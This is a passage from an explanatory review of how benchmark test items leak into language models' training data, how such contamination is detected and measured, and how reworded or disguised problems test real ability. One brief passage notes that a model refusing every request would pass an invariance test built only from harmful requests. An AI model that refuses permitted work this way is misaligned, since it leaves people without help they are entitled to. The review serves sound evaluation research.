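| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Merely similar items | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | *ARC-Challenge* |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
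| Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| Merely similar items | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** | | | *HumanEval* |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Merely similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it can't simply have recalled the mysteries it had trained on. It learned to solve this type of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning improvement on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Part of the gain came from the quality of the worked solutions. In a shorter run on exact duplicates, the model reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

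The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than eight points. Many of the "held-out" puzzles were already in Olmo's training data.

The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a flat score there may only mean that the test was too hard. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions and has little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the best of the three controls, because it consists of short programming exercises like those in MBPP and Olmo did reasonably well on it. It is also the one that showed transfer, with Olmo's score rising by 11.7 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. That rise is about 2.2 standard errors if the two runs are treated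 as independent, compared with 1.5 for the gain on the held-out half of MBPP.

The gains on held-out items suggest that practice on the same type of problem is enough to raise scores, whether or not anyone would call it contamination. For a held-out mystery, the duplicates in the training data are of other mysteries, so they are merely similar items. The runs with merely similar items are meant to show that duplication matters and a shared topic does not, but they are a weak test of this for MuSR, because even the closest items in Olmo's data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a mystery of this kind.

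Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, which gives 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test item. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained fresh copies with 500 of those examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the copies that had seen duplicates did 10 to 11 points better on the held-out mysteries.

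This dose is realistic for each item, but it made murder mysteries 5% of all the training examples. The Olmo copy trained with duplicates showed no benefit after five passes, and part of its later lead came from a fall in the clean copy's score from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models are better evidence, since their clean copies improved with training and the copies with duplicates improved more.

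### When the training data are closed

If the training data are secret, an evaluator can give a model the opening of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an elaborate version of this check for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects for which the model has to write the fix. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to try to draw memorized details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes.

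These examples vary in strength. Gemini received only a task's ID and a request for the text, and it produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. The prompt contained almost none of this information. Claude received a summary of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment in the code word for word. But that comment had been in Astropy's public code before the fix deleted it, so the quotation is good evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy and weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

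OpenAI also found a case where such knowledge helped. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included, from memory, the software release that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its check never recovered a complete fix. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so a benchmark with fairly few leaks can still be a poor test.

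Another version of the check hides part of a question. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried two methods on the same 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Searching the web for matching eight-word runs together with the right answer flagged 13.8% of the questions. Asking six models to fill in a hidden word or a hidden wrong answer flagged 72.5% on average. The second figure is hard to believe as a measure of memorization, because the rest of a sentence often makes the hidden word easy to guess. Most people can complete "Water boils at 100 degrees ___ at sea level" without having seen the exam. For the hidden word, the paper compares the models with a random guess from the whole vocabulary, which would succeed about 0.002% of the time. A better baseline would be the models' success on questions written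 after their training ended.

*Likelihood tests* use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word of a text. A text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few improbable words, so a method called Min-K% looks only at the least probable ones. If even those are fairly probable, the model may have been trained on the text. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this works well for exact copies and less well for paraphrases. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes another test, which compares the probability of a benchmark's questions in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order should be no more probable than any other, and the chance that it is more probable than all of 999 random shuffles is 1 in 1,000. The test is statistically sound, but it can't detect paraphrases or questions that entered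 the training data one at a time.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC. For each item *x* in a dataset, they measure the average log-probability of its words, put another item from the same dataset in front of it, and measure again. If Δ(*x*) is the second figure minus the first, the score for a dataset of *N* items is

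$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0],$$

or the share of items that the example made *less* predictable. With an unfamiliar dataset, an example usually helps because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the dataset already knows these, and the example may disrupt what it has memorized. In tests on models with known training data, a randomly chosen training dataset scored higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

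Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning but not proof that a dataset was in the training data. When they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score also rose sharply on unseen MMLU questions. CoDeC therefore measures a model's familiarity with a type of text. This is useful for finding shallow generalization, but it can't show that a particular question leaked.

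### How often the detectors are right

Much of CoDeC's success came from comparing training text with newer text of other kinds. It is harder to tell whether a developer trained on one part of a benchmark but not another. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detectors on 25 models in 335 cases with known answers. The detectors were right in 201, or 60%.

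Besides CoDeC, they tested LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several likelihood scores and compares the suspect data with similar data that the model has certainly never seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the unseen data with generated text when no unseen data exist. In the first experiment, they ran each detector on 2,000 documents from each source to determine whether Pythia, a family of open models, had trained on them. It had in half of the 32 cases. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 cases. CoDeC gave a positive result every time and was right in 16, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12. The last two agreed in only four cases, and both were wrong in all four.

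The best detector did worse on OLMo 2, which had trained on one part of a mathematics benchmark but not on two other benchmarks. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 18 cases and CoDeC in nine, while always answering no would have given the right answer in 15. LLM Dataset Inference wrongly flagged the training sections of both unused benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it picked up a difference in difficulty or style between these sections and the test sections. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference's main problem is a shortage of text. It got 23 of 32 cases right, instead of 12, when its generator could learn from nearly the full sources.

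*EvalSafetyGap* points out that detectors may also disagree because they look for different things. A test for exact copies and a test for a familiar style can both work properly and give opposite answers. But that can't explain most of the errors here, since Zarzecki and colleagues knew what the models had trained on.

A negative result may simply mean that the benchmark was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many questions a detector needs. Let α be the share of questions that the model saw in training, and *e* the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting contamination and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is roughly

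$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2.$$

If *e* is 1 and the model saw a tenth of the questions, the detector needs about 620 questions. If the model saw only 2%, the detector needs about 15,500, but the MBPP test set has only 257. These estimates are optimistic, because the formula underestimated the number of questions needed in all nine channels where Shihab and colleagues checked it most carefully.

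They also added test questions to the training data of a small model. The gap was 1.01 standard deviations when the model had seen exact copies, 0.70 when it had seen paraphrases, and indistinguishable from zero when it had seen only the answers. By the formula, detecting paraphrases takes about twice as many questions as detecting exact copies, so the duplicates that word filters miss are also harder to detect from the model's behavior.

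### Presence, use and difficulty

Finding a question in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned from it. Olmo 3 solved only about 46% of the MBPP exercises before the extra training, although its data contained a duplicate of every one. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage, whose data included exact copies of about half the test. Spiesberger and colleagues think those copies probably explain the rise, but the copies clearly didn't let the model recall every answer.

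Failing to find a question proves even less. A search of 1% of a collection has a 99% chance of missing a text that occurs once, and about a 90% chance of missing one that occurs ten times. Developers of closed models may also generate many rephrased exercises, which would make duplicates more common in their data than in Olmo's.

Comparing a model's scores on questions with and without duplicates can overstate the effect of duplicates, because the questions that have them may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, presumably because more people write about them. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and a model that has memorized nothing solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. If 90 easy and 60 hard problems have duplicates, the model will solve 56% of the problems with duplicates and 32%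 of the others. The entire 24-point gap comes from difficulty. Comparing problems of equal difficulty would remove most of the gap, but training models with and without the same test items is a cleaner method.

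## Training models on known data to measure memorization

Researchers who build the training data can choose at random which texts to include. The included and excluded texts are then alike on average, both in difficulty and in ways nobody measured, so any difference in the model's performance on the two groups beyond what chance would produce comes from training on the included texts.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, applied this method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained the models on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and randomly chose how many times to insert each test question, from zero to 256. With the smaller training set, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. On questions that were never inserted, the models did little or no better than models trained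 without any insertions, and on WinoGrande, which consists of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, they did worse. Models that had seen a WinoGrande question in one format, such as multiple choice, did worse on it in the other format than on questions they had never seen.

These models had learned the answers but not the task. In contrast, fine-tuning a model on duplicated murder mysteries improved its performance on unseen ones, but that training was concentrated and used worked solutions.

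### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn the comparison between models trained with and without an item into a formula. For a training item *x*, counterfactual memorization is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)].$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* is the model's performance on *x*. The first average covers subsets that contain *x*, and the second covers subsets that don't.

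Suppose researchers train 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data, so that about 100 have seen any given item and 300 haven't. The item's score is the share of the first group that answers correctly minus the share of the second. If 98% of the first group and 95% of the second can answer "What is 27 × 14?", the score is 0.03, and seeing the question in training made almost no difference. If 70% of the first group and 1% of the second can correctly give a minor official's middle name, the score is 0.69. Researchers can use the same 400 models to score every item in the data.

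Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three text collections. They scored memorization of a text as the difference in the share of its tokens predicted correctly between models trained on it and models not trained on it. A news item written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and an ordinary report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two stock-option notices from the same template scored about 0.04, because the models could predict either one from similar notices they had seen.

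A low memorization score doesn't prove that a model has learned a rule. If the training data contain 20 paraphrases of a test question, removing one barely changes the model's performance, so the score would be near zero even for a model that only recalls the answer. To detect this kind of recall, researchers would have to remove all the paraphrases at once. A text can also score low because it is too hard for the models to learn even when they train on it.

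The other drawback, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, is that the measure requires both the training data and repeated training. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute because it uses just two models, trained in the same way on complementary halves of the data. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy because it depends on a single split and a single pair of training runs.

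### How many bits a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits. They divide what a model stores about its training data into *unintended memorization*, which is information about the particular dataset, and *generalization*, which is information about the process that produced the data. To separate the two, they use a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. The unintended memorization of a text *x* is roughly

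$$\log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

or the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model. One of their examples is the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?", which has a 31-digit answer. If the reference model can do arithmetic and gives the right answer a probability of one half, at most one bit of that answer can count as memorized. For 31 random digits, the figure could be as high as 103 bits. Counterfactual memorization follows the same idea, with a model that never saw *x* as the reference.

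Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, the total information a model stored rose and then leveled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little.

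The measured capacity depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method to small models trained to memorize random answers to short equations, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Both figures are estimates of what the models stored during training, so the true limits could be higher.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so it can't have stored more than a tiny part of the text word for word. But benchmarks are much smaller. The test set of MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions, is about 1.4 million tokens long. At 5 bits per token, about 2 million parameters could store it.

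Morris and colleagues also found that a model can recite a text without having memorized it. They gave models the first 32 tokens of passages and checked whether the models continued them exactly. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the models succeeded about as often on passages they had never seen as on training passages, so their successes on training passages were due to generalization.

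### Copies of a mathematics test in the training text

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size (34 million to 344 million parameters) and number of copies, so the contaminated and clean models were tested on the same questions.

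A single copy had a measurable effect on *loss*, which is the model's average surprise at each token of the reference solutions. To compare this effect with that of more computing power, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

$$L = E + C_0\, C^{-\alpha},$$

where *C* is the amount of computing used for training and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean data, *E* came to 3.594. Nearly all the models that had seen even one copy went below that, and they conclude that one copy can be worth more than an infinite amount of clean training.

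That conclusion relies on extrapolating from five small models. A loss of 3.594 is equivalent to choosing among about 36 equally likely tokens at every step. A model that can solve competition problems must predict their solutions much better than that. The finding that one copy lowers the loss is better supported than the estimate of the floor.

One copy was also not enough for the models to solve the problems. Accuracy stayed near that of clean models up to about 10 copies and jumped to nearly perfect at about 100. A text can become easier to predict long before a model can recite it, which may explain an apparent conflict with *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which calls word-for-word memorization after one exposure an illusion. A hundred copies is also a large share of the training data, about 2% of the tokens for the largest model and 20% for the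 smallest.

The models had memorized particular texts. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less at every level of contamination. But the uncontaminated models scored no better, because models this small can't do competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show how contamination would affect a model that already has some ability to solve such problems.

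Reciting a solution is also harder than picking a memorized option on a multiple-choice test, since one wrong token can take the model off the stored path. If the loss at position *t* is *L<sub>t</sub>*, the chance of reproducing all *T* tokens is exp(−Σ*L<sub>t</sub>*). With a constant loss of 0.01, that is 37% for a solution of 100 tokens and 2% for one of 400. In most of the models, the loss fell along the solution approximately as

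$$L_t = E + A\,t^{-\alpha},$$

where *E* is now the loss that remains far into a solution. If *E* is above zero, the risk never goes away and long solutions fail. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the losses add up to a finite total, so a model that gets through the beginning can recite a solution of any length. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "deterministic lock-in". In between, with *E* near zero and *α* at or below 1, the model can recite fairly long solutions but eventually fails.

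*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to its learned probabilities. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. With 1,000 copies, overall accuracy fell by a factor of about 40, compared with about 2 for models with ten copies or fewer.

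Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. A sharp drop in performance at temperature 1 is a reasonable warning sign of memorization, but the comparison doesn't include a model that can actually solve the problems, and random sampling can derail a real calculation too. A model that has memorized its solutions firmly enough would also pass the test.

### What later training does to a leak

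Further training on other text weakens memorization. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, when the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed any memorization of them by the end. Memorization was stronger when the texts appeared in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout training. These results alone don't show that old leaks are harmless.

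Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that a model's test scores may not show whether its earlier training data included the test questions. They continued training four existing models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from MBPP and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The other version's data included none. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones.

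The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official practice questions, which contained no leaks. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked answers for some models and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, for others. After either kind of training, the contaminated models again scored higher, usually by 2 to 4 percentage points. They had retained the leaked information, and training on similar questions helped them use it again.

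After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two related benchmarks that had not leaked. In the larger models, supervised fine-tuning widened the gap between the advantages on GSM8K and GSMPlus, while reinforcement learning narrowed it. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning can turn leaked questions into a more general skill.

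The evidence for this is suggestive at best. GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, so a gain on it may come from familiarity with the originals. HumanEval is a better test of transfer. The leaked questions also used the same prompt as the later evaluation, which may have taught the models a useful format. The gaps are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 60% accuracy the paper's formula gives a margin of about 3.7 points on the difference between two models, and that doesn't include random variation between training runs. The results for the four models are mostly in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single result.

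Schaeffer and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of those problems, and raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with new numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. Apparently, the heavily contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the stored solutions, and the forgetting affected their test loss more, so a model's benchmark score can fall even as its ability improves.

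### Learning curves as evidence

If memorizing and generalizing happen at different times, the order in which a model learns things might reveal how it learns. Jian and Manning (2026) used this idea in *Humans and transformer LMs* to test two theories of how children learn grammar. In one, children first store individual examples and later generalize from them. In the other, they form abstract categories early and then learn the peculiarities of each word.

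Jian and Manning tracked which words GPT-2 small predicted during training after phrases such as "gave the book to the", where a recipient should follow, and "went to the", where a place should follow. The predictions began to differ between these two classes of verbs about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs of the same class. For two other classes, both differences appeared at once. In a simple program that only counted which words occurred with each verb, the differences within a class appeared first. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction drives the model's learning.

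Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a program with no abstractions at all can produce the same curve. Their learner keeps a separate tally for each verb and never shares information between verbs. After *n* observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a following word *t* as

$$\hat P(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV},$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000, and *k* is a number of imaginary observations of every word that the learner starts with. When *k* is 0.1, a single observation raises a word's probability from 0.1% to about 1.1%. When *k* is 1, the same observation raises it only to 0.2%.

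Changing *k* alone reversed the order in which the differences appeared. With *k* at 0.1, differences between individual verbs appeared first in 98% of the simulations. With *k* at 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70%, and differences between individual verbs in 17%. This is partly because of how the two events are defined. Class differences count as soon as distances between classes are consistently larger than distances within them, however small both are, whereas differences between individual verbs have to exceed a fixed size. A learner that changes its estimates slowly can therefore meet the first condition well before the second.

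Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that the order of the two events can't rule out that GPT-2 works like their tallies. Another of Jian and Manning's findings could serve as a partial reply. They found that the probabilities of particular nouns, such as "family" and "airport", rose and fell together for longer across verbs of the same class than across verbs of different classes. Houghton and Kapatsinski did not test for that pattern in their simulations, although a slow enough tally might well reproduce it, since verbs of one class share many of their nouns.

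An experiment with an artificial grammar provides a firmer standard. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at either the beginning or the end. Someone who knows these rules and nothing else has to allow for 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> equally likely sentences, so each one carries

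$$\log_2(2 \times 10^6) \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}.$$

Someone who doesn't know the rules needs 35.44 bits per sentence. Knowing the grammar can't reduce the average below 20.93 bits, so if a model averages fewer on sentences from its training data, it must have learned something about that particular sample.

The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E. In all three models tested, the bits needed for familiar and new sentences first fell together toward 20.93. A tally of whole sentences could not produce the drop for new sentences, because it would contain no information about new combinations. The smallest model stayed near that level. In the largest, the bits needed for familiar sentences later fell below it, while those for new sentences rose well above it. Because the training set contained half of all grammatical sentences, memorizing it perfectly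 would save only one more bit per familiar sentence. The rise for new sentences is therefore the more visible sign of memorization.

The researchers can calculate this standard only because they wrote the grammar. Nobody can calculate the corresponding number for English or competition mathematics, and a reference model like the one Morris and colleagues use is only a substitute.

The results are also relevant to Morris and colleagues' claim that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. Recording which half of the combinations was in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest model, with roughly 200,000 parameters, could store about seven times that much, yet it still learned the grammar first. However, Morris and colleagues mainly compared models trained on different amounts of data, while the grammar experiment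 followed each model over the course of training.

Song and Ye explain when a model generalizes by comparing how fast it memorizes with how fast it learns the rule. They trained small models on division in modular arithmetic and timed how long models of the same size took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small models generalized immediately, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorize the data, because they learned the rule faster than they could have memorized the answers. As models get larger, memorization speeds up more than rule learning does, and larger models often memorized first and generalized later, which researchers call *grokking*.

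Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, found a similar race between learning a rule and memorizing the training data in image generators trained on small grids. The rule was that every group of cells had to contain an even number of dark ones. It took about ten times longer to learn with groups of three cells than with groups of two, and about ten times longer again with groups of four. How soon the models began copying training grids depended mainly on how many grids there were. With groups of six, the same model memorized 1,024 or 2,048 grids without learning the rule, but learned it when trained on about 4,000 or more.

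Real text contains many rules and many isolated facts, so a model probably both generalizes and memorizes throughout training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much word-for-word memorization in Pythia-1B happens early. But some of the passages it counts as memorized are standard pieces of code, and a model might complete those without having stored them.

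### From small models to frontier systems

Some measurements made on small models have also held for larger ones. Morris and colleagues used small models to predict how well a simple test could distinguish the training texts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from other texts. The predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

The effects of leaked test data can also depend on model size. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) added ten copies of translation tests to the training data late in training. On German to English, the leak raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 26.5 to 30.0 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 33.6 to 42.6 for an 8-billion-parameter model. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needed about 5.9 times as many tokens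 to forget a leak to the same extent.

Larger training sets reduce memorization. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the same number of copies when the copies were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Frontier systems have more parameters and more data than any model in these experiments, so a threshold such as "about 100 copies" can't be applied to them.

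A leak also can't raise a strong model's score as much. If a model would solve a problem 95% of the time without having seen it, counterfactual memorization for that problem can't exceed 0.05, while for a model that can't do the task at all, it can approach 1. Experiments on small models and hard tests therefore tend to show the largest effects from contamination.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrated its method on 74 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with known training data, then audited 47 public models. Contamination raised their scores by similar amounts and rarely changed their ranking. Leaderboard scores may therefore overstate what models can do even when the ranking is correct.

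Better experiments on large models don't have to be prohibitively expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combined many controlled insertions of data in a single training run and reproduced earlier results on contamination and forgetting. A developer could do the same with a frontier model by writing new test questions, choosing half of them at random and adding only those to the training data. Outside evaluators can't control the training data, so they have to vary the questions instead.

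## Changing the wording or the problem and comparing the answers

An evaluator who can't see a model's training data can still ask a question, change it and ask again. An *invariance test* changes the surface of the question but not the right answer. After asking "What is 27 × 14?", the evaluator might ask how many pencils are in 14 boxes of 27, and the answer should still be 378. A *contrast test* makes a small surface change that changes the right answer. "What is 27 + 14?" differs from the original question by one character, but its answer is 41.

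Each test catches an error that the other misses. A model that answers 378 whenever the numbers 27 and 14 appear together would solve the pencil problem but get 27 + 14 wrong. A model that can add and multiply only when the problem is written in symbols would get 27 + 14 right but fail the pencil problem.

A model that refuses every request also passes any invariance test made up only of harmful requests, however the evaluator rewords them. To detect this, the evaluator has to ask something harmless in similar words, such as how to keep a dog away from rat poison. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites work in which slight rewording led models to contradict their own moral judgments.

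### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy. Ma and colleagues replace the symbols in a task with unfamiliar ones. In binary addition, for example, A can stand for 0 and B for 1:

```
01000110 + 00011111 = 01100101
ABAAABBA + AAABBBBB = ABBAABAB
```

If Γ is a model's accuracy with the usual symbols and Γ<sub>M</sub> its accuracy with the new ones, their "memory dependence score" is

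$$\Delta = \Gamma - \Gamma_M.$$

A model that applies the rule regardless of the symbols should have a Δ near 0. A model that fails both versions will too, so they interpret Δ together with Γ.

Even then, Δ can rise because a model has improved. When the researchers prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to work step by step, its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 0.22 to 0.50, and its Δ for replaced numbers rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Ma and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompting may strengthen a model's reliance on familiar symbols. But Δ would also rise from 0.23 to 0.50 if a model went from 25% right with the usual symbols and 2% with new ones to 60% and 10%, even though it would then get five times as many of the unfamiliar versions right.

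They also found that replacing the numbers did more damage than replacing the operator (0.42 against 0.11 for Llama-3.3-70B). They conclude that models memorize particular numbers. Another explanation may be that the numbers take more translating, since the sum above has 16 digits and one plus sign.

A second measure follows each question separately. Suppose 100 questions come out like this:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
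|---|---|---|
| Original right | 72 | 18 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 2 |

Accuracy falls by 10 points, from 90% to 80%. But 18 of the 90 right answers, or 20%, flipped to wrong, and the drop hides this because eight answers flipped the other way. The flips also show how likely the drop is to be chance. If *a* answers go from right to wrong and *b* from wrong to right, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}},$$

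and values above about 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Here *z* is 1.96, right on the border. If ten answers had flipped to wrong and none had flipped back, the drop would be the same, but *z* would be 3.2.

Some answers flip even when the wording stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that gets each question right 80% of the time will miss a fifth of the questions it got right the first time if the evaluator asks them again. To judge how much rewording matters, the evaluator therefore needs a baseline flip rate from asking the original questions twice.

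In a contrast test, the evaluator can also count how often the model gives the original question's answer to the altered one. For example, if 27 × 14 is changed to 27 + 14, a model that answers 378 has probably responded to the familiar multiplication question, while one that answers 43 has probably just made an arithmetic error.

### A grade-school test and its audit

The best-known test of this kind is now mostly of historical interest. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned problems from GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), the original paper reported that scores varied between versions, fell when the numbers changed, and fell by as much as 65% when a problem included an irrelevant statement. Adding irrelevant statements lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%.

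The smaller effects raised statistical objections. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a blog post that used this paper as its case study, recommended that researchers report confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. A model whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% on a set of 100 questions, so its scores should vary somewhat between versions.

A drop of 32 points is too large to be chance, but ambiguous questions might explain it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a rerun of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant statements, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added statement was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected statement gave the price of the goods in last month's sale, €12 each, which leaves the reader with two possible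 prices. An approved statement was about a worker's unpaid days off in a month that the question didn't cover.

On all the new questions, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the approved ones, they fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With so few questions, the rerun could still have missed a drop of a few points. The filter may also have favored the models, since a statement that one model easily recognizes as irrelevant is unlikely to mislead another. A second judge, Opus, approved 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. So there is no longer much reason to think that adding an irrelevant sentence greatly lowers leading models' scores on grade-school mathematics.

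### Competition problems in disguise

If a model fails after the numbers in a problem are changed, it is unclear whether its reasoning or its arithmetic went wrong. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the mathematics the same and changes only how the text is presented. It applies 13 alterations to the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Some put "not not" before adjectives, or replace words with their opposites and supply a glossary. Others reverse the words, interleave two problems or write the text into a grid. The prompt explains how to decode the text whenever decoding is needed.

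"FIND 27 TIMES 14" shows how much the choice of disguise matters. With dots for spaces, two of the grids would look like this:

```
back and forth      down and up

F I N D             F . T 4
. 7 2 .             I 7 I 1
T I M E             N 2 M .
4 1 . S             D . E S
```

In the grid on the left, the text runs along the rows and reverses direction with each row, so parts of many words stay readable. In the grid on the right, it runs down the first column and up the next, which breaks every word into single letters. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% in the first format and 65% in the second. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller open model, solved 16% in the first and about 1% in the second.

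Across all 13 alterations, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. The five open models lost much more, with average losses of up to 54% and losses of up to 100% on some alterations. Every model handled vocabulary changes fairly well. The open models failed mainly when the alteration scrambled the order of the text or broke up the words.

This doesn't show that the open models can't do the mathematics. To get an altered problem right, a model has to decode it and then solve it, so

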